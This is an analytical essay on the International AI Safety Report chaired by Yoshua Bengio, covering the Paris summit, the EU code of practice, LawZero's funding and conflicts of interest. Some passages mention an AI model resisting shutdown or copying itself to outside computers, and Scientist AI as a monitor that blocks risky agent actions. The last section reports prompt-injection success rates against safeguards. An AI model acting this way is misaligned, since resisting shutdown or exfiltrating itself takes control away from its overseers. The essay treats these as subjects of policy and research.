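US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He described AI as an opportunity that the Trump administration "will not squander" and said that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025). He did want to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse. Reuters' *Exclusive-Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) had reported a few days earlier that the US AI Safety Institute's technical staff would not attend,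 although they were among the American officials best qualified to discuss the report.

The United States refused to sign the statement, and its reasons are not entirely clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in The Times that the Americans had demanded a text that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final version leaves out existential risk but mentions the environment and the UN several times. If The Times was right, those references would be enough to explain the refusal.

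Britain also refused to sign, but because it thought the statement did too little. Downing Street said the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, 2025). Two weeks later, a minister added in a written answer to Parliament that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration (Vallance, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some speculated that Britain mostly wanted to side with Washington (Figueiredo and Hersey, *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*, 2025).

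According to the official account, Britain wanted more attention to some of the dangers the report covers. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Kyle as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". This goes further than the report, which says that losing control would not necessarily be catastrophic.

China signed the Paris statement, having stayed out of the one in Seoul. Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit* says that Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat then working at Tsinghua University, had a "testy exchange" with Bengio. The sharpest remark about the 298-page International AI Safety Report came from a former Chinese ambassador to Britain, presumably Fu. *AI Action Summit Report*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that the former ambassador suggested "TL:DR" ("too long; didn't read") for it.

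The signatures show very little about what governments thought of Bengio's work. The Paris statement does not mention the report, so a government could not reject the report by refusing to sign. Of the 30 countries with a nominee on his Panel, 24 signed in Paris. The other six, Britain, the United States, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey, had all signed the Seoul statement that noted the interim report. Brazil, China and Ireland signed in Paris but not in Seoul. If each signature were a vote on the report, nine governments would have changed their minds within nine months.

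### Bengio's response and the case for a wider summit

Bengio responded in a post on X, quoted by Axios, that "science shows" AI poses major risks on a timescale that requires world leaders to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity". He did not complain in those two statements about how the summit had treated the report.

But he did attribute more to science than his report had found. The International AI Safety Report says that experts disagree about how soon the most dangerous abilities might arrive. It was also not supposed to make policy judgements, such as how seriously leaders should take an uncertain risk. He could have said that the evidence did not rule out major risks within a few years, and that in his own opinion leaders should act on that possibility. His shorter statement sounded like a finding because he had just finished summarising the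 evidence.

Stuart Russell, one of Bengio's senior advisers, called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Euronews (2025). Amodei wanted the next summit to discuss how democracies could keep their lead in AI, whereas Bengio had said at the École normale supérieure that competition from the Chinese company DeepSeek had "sped up the race", to the detriment of safety.

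Others thought the summit was right to cover more subjects. Rebecca Finlay, chief executive of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and campaigners together, told Axios that "the right conversations are happening because the right people are here". She was confident that the conversations included safety, even if the official outcomes brought no tangible progress. The report's Secretariat had thanked Finlay for her support and comments.

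In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Müller and Spielkamp, two directors of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the emergence of AI's sustainability as a subject for international politics. The trade union leader Christy Hoffman warned in Paris that AI was likely to displace many millions of workers within five years. Her members had more reason to worry about losing their jobs than about an AI system escaping human control.

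These are good reasons to widen a summit, and Bengio's own report discusses both energy use and jobs, but a meeting with five tracks and about a thousand participants had room for extreme risks too. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the subjects should be kept apart, because combining extreme risks with economic growth and inclusion would weaken the work on all of them. He thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit back toward Bletchley's goals, and wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to cooperate on security through separate channels. If they did, the summits would become a less useful place to present a report on AI safety.

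### Why Paris was cooler than Seoul

Neither the report's lack of recommendations nor late publication explains the difference between its reception in Paris and the interim report's in Seoul. The interim report made no recommendations either, and ministers in Seoul still named it in their statement. It had appeared only four days before that summit, while the full report came out twelve days before the one in Paris.

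Changes of government explain part of the reception. Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January and dropped the rules that Joe Biden had tried to impose on AI developers, so the American delegation had little interest in a safety report. Britain had also elected a new government since the Seoul summit, but it kept Bengio as Chair and strongly endorsed the report. Macron, however, was president throughout, and his organisers had been working with their five groups since the summer of 2024, months before the American election.

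The evidence for economic competition is better. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in attracting data centres than in discussing safety. The executives had an interest in saying so, but the investments announced that week support their account. DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had also encouraged governments to back AI companies of their own. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from safety at the earlier summits to the adoption of AI.

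The strongest evidence points to the hosts' priorities, which competition had probably influenced. France renamed the event, made safety part of one track in five and left the report off the programme. Britain had co-hosted the Seoul summit and put the interim report on the ministers' programme there, but in Paris it was a guest. Chappaz had signed the foreword, but nobody in charge of the agenda had as great a stake in the report as the British had in Seoul.

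Bengio's reputation is the hardest explanation to test, because officials who distrusted him might not have said so publicly. The ITU summary calls his work "The Yoshua Bengio Safety Report" and describes it as "out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". This criticism is strange, because the report proposes no rules and devotes more than a quarter of its main text to technical tools. The summary's writer may have confused the report with Bengio's campaign for regulation, and Bengio had made that mistake easier by presenting the report and calling for regulation in the same talk. But this is one person's summary, and no delegation seems to have given his campaigning as a reason for ignoring the report.

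In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream had strengthened since Seoul, with new evidence about biological weapons and OpenAI's o3 model, but the politics stream had become less favorable, and the Paris summit's hosts had other priorities. A policy entrepreneur free to choose the timing might have waited for a more receptive audience, but Bengio published for the summit, on the schedule governments had set.

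### A new name for the Secretariat's host

On 14 February, three days after the summit, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The change fitted Britain's complaint that the Paris statement had neglected national security, and it brought British language closer to the new American administration's.

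Eight of the ten Secretariat staff named in the 2025 report worked at the institute, and the other two were at Mila. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Global Insights on AI Safety* (2025), Britain had committed to keeping the Secretariat until a permanent international institution could take over. The institute continued to host it after being renamed.

The new name did not change the rules or the report's scope, which Bengio still decided. He could keep a section on bias even though the institute would no longer focus on the subject. But the staff who gathered comments on that section now worked for a body with a narrower mission, and critics could reasonably ask whether the institute's priorities would influence their work. Moving the Secretariat would have removed that concern, but no permanent institution was ready to host it. The only international scientific body the Paris statement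 named was the UN panel, which governments had not yet created.

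## The European code of practice and other uses of the report

While the Paris summit was ignoring the report, Bengio was helping the European Union write rules for AI companies. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets obligations for developers of general-purpose AI but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can easily show that it complies with the Act.

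On 30 September 2024, the day after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission announced who would lead the drafting of the code of practice. Bengio was named chair of the working group on technical risk mitigation (notice reprinted in IEU Monitoring, 2024). At least four of the other twelve chairs and vice-chairs had also worked on the International AI Safety Report. Daniel Privitera, the report's lead writer, became one of Bengio's two vice-chairs. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired the group on companies' internal governance. Nuria Oliver, a member of the report's Expert Advisory Panel, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's writers, was a vice-chair of the same group.

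The European Commission mentioned the report when describing Privitera and Oliver but not Bengio, whose description covers his Turing Award and academic posts. It chose the chairs from experts who had answered a public call, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bengio therefore presumably put himself forward, as a policy entrepreneur would, though nobody has shown that he did so for the British post.

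The two jobs overlapped. The chairs published a second draft of the code on 19 December 2024, met companies in the week of 20 January and held a plenary meeting on 27 January, two days before the report came out. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had commented on drafts of the report, would also have to decide whether to sign the code. If either company objected to a passage in the report, its objection went to someone who was also drafting the code.

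### What companies have to do

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, November 2024) covered three subjects under technical risk mitigation: the safeguards a company should have for each level of danger, the safety reports it should write, and how it should decide whether to continue developing a model or release it. The safety chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) covers all three. Three working groups wrote that chapter together, so it is impossible to tell which sentences came from Bengio's group.

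A company developing a model that might help people make biological weapons must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each level would require. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest level reached so far. It then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people find a way around the safeguards. If so, it may proceed. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risk again.

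The safeguards could include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or giving access only to vetted users at first. The company must also protect the model from theft. It has to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attempt. It also has to plan for insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside computers.

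Before putting the model on the market, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, so the code only partly answers Bengio's complaint about corporations grading their own homework. It does require companies to explain their criteria to the regulator and, in most cases, to give outside evaluators free access to their models.

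### From evidence to rules

The 2025 report could leave open the dispute about loss of control, but a company needs to know whether it must test for the risk. Samwald and colleagues made loss of control one of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They define loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The report's definition is narrower because it also requires that there be no clear way to regain control.

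Bengio favoured the precautionary principle, but the 2025 report left it out. The code's signatories accept the principle's "important role", particularly where there is too little data to assess a risk fully. The EU had long used the principle in environmental law, so its inclusion was a limited personal victory for Bengio. The code's list of optional safeguards is closer to his own interests. It includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", in line with his calls for AI that is safe by design.

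The code resembles the paper in Science more than the report, because it makes companies justify their decisions to a regulator. But the AI Act already required developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce serious risks, report accidents and protect the models from theft. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the interim report, and the Act's preamble mentioned weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control, so the code's drafters could have arrived at much the same list without reading Bengio's assessment.

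The lists also differ on discrimination, which is evidence against the report being the source. The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination among its main risks. The final version moved it to a longer list of examples for companies to consider, although the International AI Safety Report treats bias as an established harm. Hugging Face had warned in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, that risks "more grounded in recent evidence" might receive too few resources. Identifying risks was mainly another working group's job, so Bengio was not chiefly responsible for the change. The drafters did not mention the report in the opening statement of the first draft or in the recitals of the final safety chapter.

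Bengio had less power over the code than over the report. He and the other chairs had to work through comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission received the final text. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of European Parliament members alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that removed transparency provisions and weakened provisions on assessing and reducing risk. If they were right, the chairs could not protect their draft the way Bengio could protect a sentence in the report.

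He was freer to give advice, however. In a joint statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs for the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, set up a channel for whistleblowers and review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. They also wanted the strictest rules to cover fewer companies than the Act might. They had written the chapter for 5 to 15 developers, but the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years.

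The chairs also asked for a foresight unit, because it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out their consequences. The International AI Safety Report covers those developments for governments, and the EU had a nominee on its Panel, but Bengio and his colleagues evidently did not think the report was enough for a regulator. They may have been right, since an annual survey cannot replace staff who know what the office has to decide in a given week.

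Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to sign the code and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for older models (the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*). The code gave Bengio a direct part in deciding what companies should do, but there is much less evidence that his report gave him one.

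### Citation and influence

A writer can cite the report to make an existing proposal more persuasive, or may borrow its definitions or categories. Neither use proves that the report changed anyone's decision. That would require a decision that would probably have gone differently without the report.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes could halt the development of dangerous models. It uses the International AI Safety Report for its authority. The first sentence of the summary warns, "according to leading experts", of the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", and a footnote cites the report as the source. The introduction, but not the summary, adds that experts disagree about how likely this is.

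Bengio and his co-authors had used the same phrase in Science eight months before the 2025 report, in a paper calling for regulation. The phrase then appeared in the report, an official assessment, which Scholefield and colleagues cited for it in their proposal for a treaty. They could have cited the paper directly, but a report backed by thirty governments sounds more neutral.

### The Singapore Consensus

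A research agenda from Singapore borrows most clearly from the report. More than 100 people from 11 countries met there on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the agenda "builds on" the International AI Safety Report. They took their definition of general-purpose AI and many of their research proposals from it. They also credited it with inspiring their "defence-in-depth" approach, in which several layers of protection guard against the failure of any one.

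Song and colleagues used this approach to divide research into risk assessment, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring or controlling them after release. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons could fall into either of the last two categories, depending on where one draws the system's boundary. Song and colleagues matched their chapter on risk assessment to the corresponding part of the report, and claimed that 33 governments backed the report, although three of the 33 nominating bodies were international organisations.

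But the people who borrowed from the report had often written it. Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang were half of the eight-member committee that prepared the agenda's first draft. Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead, and Stephen Casper, one of its writers, helped to coordinate the text. They would already have known the report's categories, so their use of them does not show that anyone else found them useful.

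The agenda also goes beyond the report by recommending what researchers should study first. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, as an "agenda-focused complement" to the report and "not a policy document". They arrange the priorities by policy area to guide funding and standards, and argue that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. They also make society's ability to withstand failures and misuse a fourth main area of research, because attempts at prevention had shown gaps. Neither edition identifies a government or company that changed its research budget because of the report.

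### California after the veto

A decision did change in California, but the International AI Safety Report's part in it is harder to find. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to a group of experts, who published their advice on 17 June 2025 (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). They offered a framework rather than a draft law (Fisher Phillips, *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*).

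Senator Scott Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53. When the state Senate passed it on 28 May, it was mainly about protecting whistleblowers (Inside Global Tech, 2025). Wiener expanded it over the summer, and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto. Large developers now have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. A website about CalCompute, the public computing project in the bill, credits the June report with informing the final provisions, and the order of events supports this.

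If the international report influenced the law, it must have done so through the California experts, several of whom had helped to write or advise on the international report. Bommasani was a lead writer in California, Percy Liang and Dawn Song were senior advisers, and Deborah Raji worked on the writing and editing. If Bommasani cited the international report in Sacramento, he was citing his own work. A similar idea in both documents could have come from either project or from his earlier writing.

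The Californian case also counts against the view that Bengio was behind the result. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the three leaders of Newsom's group. Bommasani, Liang and Song had co-written the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised for asking for too much evidence. Bengio endorsed SB 53, but people who had disagreed with him about SB 1047 did much of the work that made a new bill acceptable to the governor.

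### A question in the House of Lords

In Britain, which had commissioned the report, Lord Tarassenko used it in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, the day the second full edition came out. He said a key finding was that AI was improving "more quickly than anticipated". He asked whether the government would set up a group of experts, run jointly by the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, to investigate progress toward superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that the AI Security Institute had recently carried out more than 30 tests of advanced models, but he did not mention the report or agree to set up the group.

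Earlier in the exchange, Leong had said that there was considerable debate about superintelligence and that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Baroness Berger thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within "the next couple of years", leaving out the word "some", which the report uses carefully. Lord Ranger then told the House that most experts expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and nobody cited the new report to settle the matter.

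Peers had other reasons to discuss the subject. Five days earlier, Lord Hunt had opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI by thanking the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). A minister who became more concerned about superintelligence that week could have been responding to the campaigners, the report or general news about AI.

### The same experts in several rooms

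The report's apparent influence may instead reflect the overlap in membership. Bengio, Bommasani, Song and others had views on testing, transparency and dangerous capabilities before they joined the report. They could have taken those views to Montreal, Brussels, Singapore and Sacramento, and the documents would have been similar even if none had influenced another. On this account, governments invited them to help with the report for the same reason they invited them everywhere else.

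The cases mostly fit this explanation. The committee that borrowed most heavily from the report, in Singapore, was half made up of its contributors. Tarassenko and the treaty's proposers, who did not contribute to the report, used it mainly as an authority. Evidence that the report had an independent effect would include a regulator with no connection to its contributors adopting one of its categories, or an official explaining that a finding had changed a decision.

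But the report could still have helped its contributors to influence policy. Working on the same text for months gave them common definitions, and may have made it easier for people who disagreed about regulation to work together later. The report also gave some of them a credential. When the Commission introduced Privitera as a drafter of its code, it told readers that he was the report's lead writer and that thirty leading AI countries supported the work. Bengio, who had appointed him lead writer, was already famous, but Privitera came from a small Berlin think tank and may have needed the introduction.

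## LawZero, public contracts and overlapping posts

Before LawZero, Bengio's posts overlapped mainly in ideas and colleagues. He launched the nonprofit laboratory in Montreal on 3 June 2025 to try to build a safe form of advanced AI, which required a great deal of money. He became its co-president and scientific director while still chairing the International AI Safety Report. The report's next edition would assess technical methods for making AI safer, and Bengio would have the final word on that assessment while leading an organisation that was developing one such method.

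### An AI without goals

LawZero calls its planned system Scientist AI. Unlike the agents that large AI companies were building, it would have no goals and take no actions. It would explain what it observes, estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and show its reasoning. The design responds to the argument about loss of control described in the interim report. An agent has a reason to stop people from switching it off even if its goal is only to fetch coffee, and removing the goal removes that reason.

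Bengio also wants Scientist AI to supervise AI agents. Suppose a hospital's agent is about to delete thousands of old patient files to free up space. Scientist AI would first estimate the probability that the deletion would harm someone, and would block it if the probability exceeded a set limit. People would have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the limit, and whoever ran the agent would have to agree to install Scientist AI.

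LawZero described the design in a white paper of 5 February 2026, two days after the second full edition of the report came out. Developers would rewrite the training data to separate facts from opinions. If a newspaper called a bridge safe, the system would learn only that the newspaper said so. Developers would not reward the system for the effects of its answers, so that it never learns to choose answers for their effects. One part of the system would propose explanations, and a neutral part would estimate how probable each one is.

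Bengio was enthusiastic about this approach before LawZero gave him a staff and a budget for it. In his Helsinki talk of June 2024, he called for heavy investment in AI that is safe by design. In February 2025, about four weeks after the first full report, he led a paper proposing Scientist AI as a safer alternative to agents.

### Who pays for LawZero

LawZero started with about $30 million from philanthropists. TIME named four of the donors: the investor Jaan Tallinn, the grant-makers Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, and the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter. Bengio told Axios that the money would support the basic research for about 18 months, so he would need more by roughly the end of 2026. A grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025 brought the total to more than $35 million.

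In February 2026 The Globe and Mail reported that Canada had signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, and that the two were discussing more than $100 million. On 16 September Canada and Germany awarded LawZero CAN$300 million ($216 million), shared between the two governments, according to an AFP story in The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That was about six times what LawZero had announced from philanthropists.

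Both governments had helped commission the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley and had nominees on its Expert Advisory Panel. In the essay *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) writes that Bengio's last documented term as Chair ended on 31 March 2026 and that he found no renewal. The award therefore came after that term, but the letter of intent came during it, in the same month as the report's new edition. Nothing suggests that either government connected the money with the report. Canada had consulted Bengio on AI for years and had already committed about $240 million to Cohere, a Toronto AI company, so it had other reasons to support a well-known local laboratory.

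Bengio told AFP the day before the award that humanity was "losing control" of AI. He had given similar warnings for two years before he had a laboratory to fund, so money does not explain his opinions. But public alarm of this kind strengthens the case for funding a laboratory that promises safe AI, so his listeners should know about LawZero. AFP told its readers about it in the same article.

Bengio fits part of the description of a policy entrepreneur because he founded LawZero to advance his idea. His earlier proposals were mostly for laws, but he now also had a technology that governments could fund. There is little evidence that he used his position as chair to raise money for LawZero. Its backers Tallinn, Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute had all previously funded work on AI's extreme risks.

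### The contracts with Mila

The UK government awarded Mila £200,000 in August 2024 for the first full report and an interim publication, which had come out three months earlier. It did not invite other bids because it said only Mila could supply the services "owing to technical reasons", but it did not explain those reasons.

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave fuller reasons for the next contract, worth £720,000. Its notice of 23 April, *International Resource* (2025), explained that the AI Security Institute needed an outside organisation to recruit, employ and pay people to produce the 2026 report, including designers, proofreaders and technical specialists to write the text.

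Officials chose Mila without competition because of "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". They considered it essential that the writers answer to him, and thought hiring them through his institute would create "a direct link". They also cited Mila's expertise in AI safety and wrote that Bengio had "tailored the organisation to best complement his research".

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology understandably wanted a direct link, but it went too far in claiming that no other organisation could provide one. The rules already let the Chair choose the writers, and a contract with another university could have made them answerable to him. Using Mila also created a problem that the notice does not mention. A writer who disagreed with Bengio had no right to a published dissent, and might now also depend on an institute he had founded for their pay.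 Mila described him that January as its scientific director, and he later became its scientific adviser. Putting the writers on the British government's payroll would have avoided that problem but created a worse one, because the report had to be independent of governments.

Under the same notice, Bengio, as Chair, was to oversee the text, choose the writers and "lead in promoting the report directly with policymakers", at conferences and in the media. His meetings with ministers about the report were part of his job, so they are weak evidence of policy entrepreneurship. But this also makes it more important to separate the report from his own proposals at such meetings, and he had not always done so, for instance at the École normale supérieure in Paris.

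By 23 April officials had prepared an assessment of possible conflicts of interest, as British procurement law requires. The award notice of 19 May, also titled *International Resource* (2025), gives estimated contract dates of 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026. LawZero also launched on 3 June, presumably by coincidence. Officials had therefore made their assessment about six weeks before LawZero became public.

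LawZero was relevant to the assessment because it was developed inside Mila, which remained its operating partner. Mila's chief executive, Valérie Pisano, joined LawZero's board in January 2026. It is unclear whether officials knew in April 2025 about the plans for LawZero, or whether they updated the assessment after the launch. Neither notice mentions LawZero or a fee for Bengio, and there is no sign that any of the £720,000 went to LawZero.

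### The Alignment Project grant

LawZero received British money through the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The AI Security Institute, which hosted the report's Secretariat, leads the project. When the project launched on 30 July 2025, the UK government described it as "guided by a world-class expert advisory board" and named Bengio first among the members.

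The fund began with £15 million and grew to more than £27 million. According to the AI Security Institute, the fund's backers include Schmidt Sciences, which was also a LawZero donor, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Bengio advises. Other backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several public research agencies.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied for funding in the first round. The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 of them and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded. The institute describes three projects as examples, starting with LawZero's project on Scientist AI, and identifies Bengio as LawZero's founder.

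### Two answers in the House of Lords

The grant amount became known after a question in the House of Lords in October 2026. Kahl, who writes about institutional governance, reports the answer to that question and another answer about the Mila contract.

In the October question, a member asked what role the advisory board had in funding decisions, what interests the board's members had declared and how they had stepped aside from decisions in the first round, and how much LawZero had received. The government replied that LawZero had a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". It did not say what interests the members had declared or how they had stepped aside. Kahl points out that this does not mean they declared nothing.

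The other question was whether the government would publish its conflicts assessment for the Mila contract, or at least a summary. The minister answered that the law required officials only to confirm that they had made an assessment, and that they had done so. The answer left open whether a summary might be published. Outsiders could not tell whether the assessment covered Bengio's position at Mila, his plans for LawZero or something else.

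The British grant was small compared with LawZero's other income. It was less than a hundredth of the later award from Canada and Germany, and under 3% of the Alignment Project's fund. If Bengio had wanted to use his British connections to finance the laboratory, he raised little money that way. But small grants can still create conflicts of interest, and the question of how the government manages them was unanswered.

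### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Someone has an actual conflict of interest when they make a decision that calls for impartiality and also affects their own interests or those of an organisation they lead. The conflict is potential if such a decision could arise but has not yet. It is only apparent if outsiders could reasonably suspect a conflict although the person has no influence over the decision. People often use the term as an accusation, but having a conflict is not in itself misconduct, and a person with an actual conflict may still decide fairly. The usual remedies are to declare the interest and let somebody else decide.

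On the published evidence, the award of the Mila contract created only an apparent conflict of interest for Bengio. The department chose the supplier, the money was for work on the report, and nothing shows that he took part in the choice. The conflict would have been actual if he had advised officials to pick Mila. Once the contract began, he also had a potential conflict, because he was choosing writers whom his own institute could employ. For example, he might have had to choose between a Mila researcher and an equally good candidate from elsewhere.

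The Lords answer is the best reply to suspicion about the grant. If the board had no part in choosing projects, Bengio had no actual conflict of interest when the reviewers chose LawZero's. The money also went to the organisation, not to him personally. But the Lords answer does not cover what happened before anyone applied. According to Kahl, the board's members were to "guide the direction and research focus" of the project. Kahl also notes that the first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board.

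If Bengio saw a draft of that call, he could have influenced the priorities by which reviewers later judged his own laboratory's proposal. That would have been an actual conflict unless he stepped aside. If the board was not involved in the call, his conflict was only potential and would arise when the board advised on later rounds. The government could settle this by saying whether it consulted the board before issuing the call.

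The AI Security Institute also had a potential conflict of interest. It relied on Bengio to deliver the report while assessing an application from his laboratory, so its staff had a reason to please him. The outside reviewers reduced the risk of favouritism, but the institute's staff drew up the shortlist and worked with the shortlisted applicants.

Bengio was not the only board member with other commitments. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions that Zico Kolter sat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI became one of the fund's backers. Few people know enough about alignment to advise on it, and most of them work for organisations that might want a grant or a say in how the money is spent. This is a good reason both to appoint people with such interests and to publish how the board handles them, since nearly every member will have something to declare.

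It is harder to tell whether so many institutions chose Bengio independently. Kahl suggests one appointment may lead to another and notes that Britain cited Bengio's place on a UN advisory board when it made him Chair in 2023. But he admits the evidence does not show whether later bodies relied on earlier choices. Bengio's Turing Award and citations would probably have put him on most shortlists anyway.

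The British government has disclosed more in another case. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, was chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, when he decided to take a job at Anthropic. In September the science minister, McDonald (2026), told a parliamentary committee that officials had assessed the "actual or perceived conflicts" and had agreed precautions in August with the interim permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and avoid using ARIA's information to the company's advantage.

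Clifford resigned as chair within days of the job becoming public but agreed to stay until November. For that period, officials also ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and told the agency to report every two weeks on how it was using the precautions.

Bengio's case may well have needed fewer precautions than Clifford's, because Clifford chaired a body that spends public money and was joining a large company, while Bengio advised a fund he did not control and led a nonprofit. But McDonald's letter shows that a minister can describe such precautions without publishing a confidential assessment, so the government could have answered the Lords in the same way.

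Kahl's main criticism is also of the institutions, not Bengio. Officials may check a contract, a grant or an appointment properly without showing that they considered how it interacts with the person's other posts. He expects Britain to consider outside roles that bear on its own decisions, but not to supervise Canadian or UN appointments. The UN scientific panel that Bengio now co-chairs assessed candidates' declarations of interests before it nominated them. Britain had less excuse for missing the connections in Bengio's case, because the institute that hosted the report's Secretariat also ran the fund that supported LawZero.

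### The Chair and the safeguards he was assessing

Bengio's most serious conflict of interest was over the report itself, although none of LawZero's British money depended on it. From June 2025 until the 2026 edition was finished, he had the final say on how the report described methods for making AI safe, while leading and raising money for a laboratory that was developing one of them. This was an actual conflict, even if he made every decision fairly. LawZero has no shareholders, but its staff, reputation and future funding depended partly on whether people thought existing methods were good enough.

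He had a similar overlap in Brussels, although he did not have final authority there. The code of practice's optional safeguards included the kind of safe-by-design techniques he favoured.

The 2026 edition discloses Bengio's LawZero affiliation next to his name, which meets the basic transparency requirement in the report's rules. But a reader who had never heard of LawZero would not learn from this that it was developing a safeguard, or how that work related to the text. A sentence beside the passages on technical methods could have explained both.

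Pillay summed up the 2026 edition as finding that efforts to reduce the risks were not keeping up with them. That conclusion suits LawZero, which needs money for a new approach, but Bengio could have approved it without that motive, because the interim report had already found existing techniques inadequate a year before LawZero existed. Stronger evidence of bias would be changes he made to favour designs like Scientist AI over rival methods, or to play down the weaknesses of those designs. Only the unpublished drafts and comments could show whether he made any such changes.

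Excluding everyone with a favourite method would have left the report without many of the people best able to judge the evidence. The other writers and advisers had their own research to defend, and Bengio had preferred AI that is safe by design long before he had a laboratory to fund. But as chair, he could overrule the others. Although the rules did not require it, he could have kept both posts and asked a senior adviser with no connection to LawZero to make the final decision on the passages about technical safeguards, and said so in the report.

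## The 2026 report and the New Delhi summit

After the Paris summit, Bengio changed how often the report came out and what it covered. He and his writers published two short Key Updates in the autumn of 2025. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the next summit opened in New Delhi.

### From a Chair's note to Key Updates

The first Key Update came out on 15 October and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The report's leaders explained why in Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. When the first edition appeared, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and nobody knew what they would lead to. Nine months later, millions of people were using them every day.

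Bengio had faced the same problem in December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 after his writers had finished. He responded with a note that he signed alone, which was quick but put his own reading ahead of the group's findings. A group took over that job for the Key Updates. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 writers and 23 senior advisers, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback. Someone who expected progress to slow could now object before publication. Bengio kept ultimate responsibility for the text, but his personal contribution was a short foreword.

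The first Key Update was about new capabilities and what they meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks and human oversight. The second was about safeguards, a subject on which Bengio had a conflict of interest because of LawZero. It found that developers had become better at training models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text designed to get around its safeguards, but that an attacker who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. It also found that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

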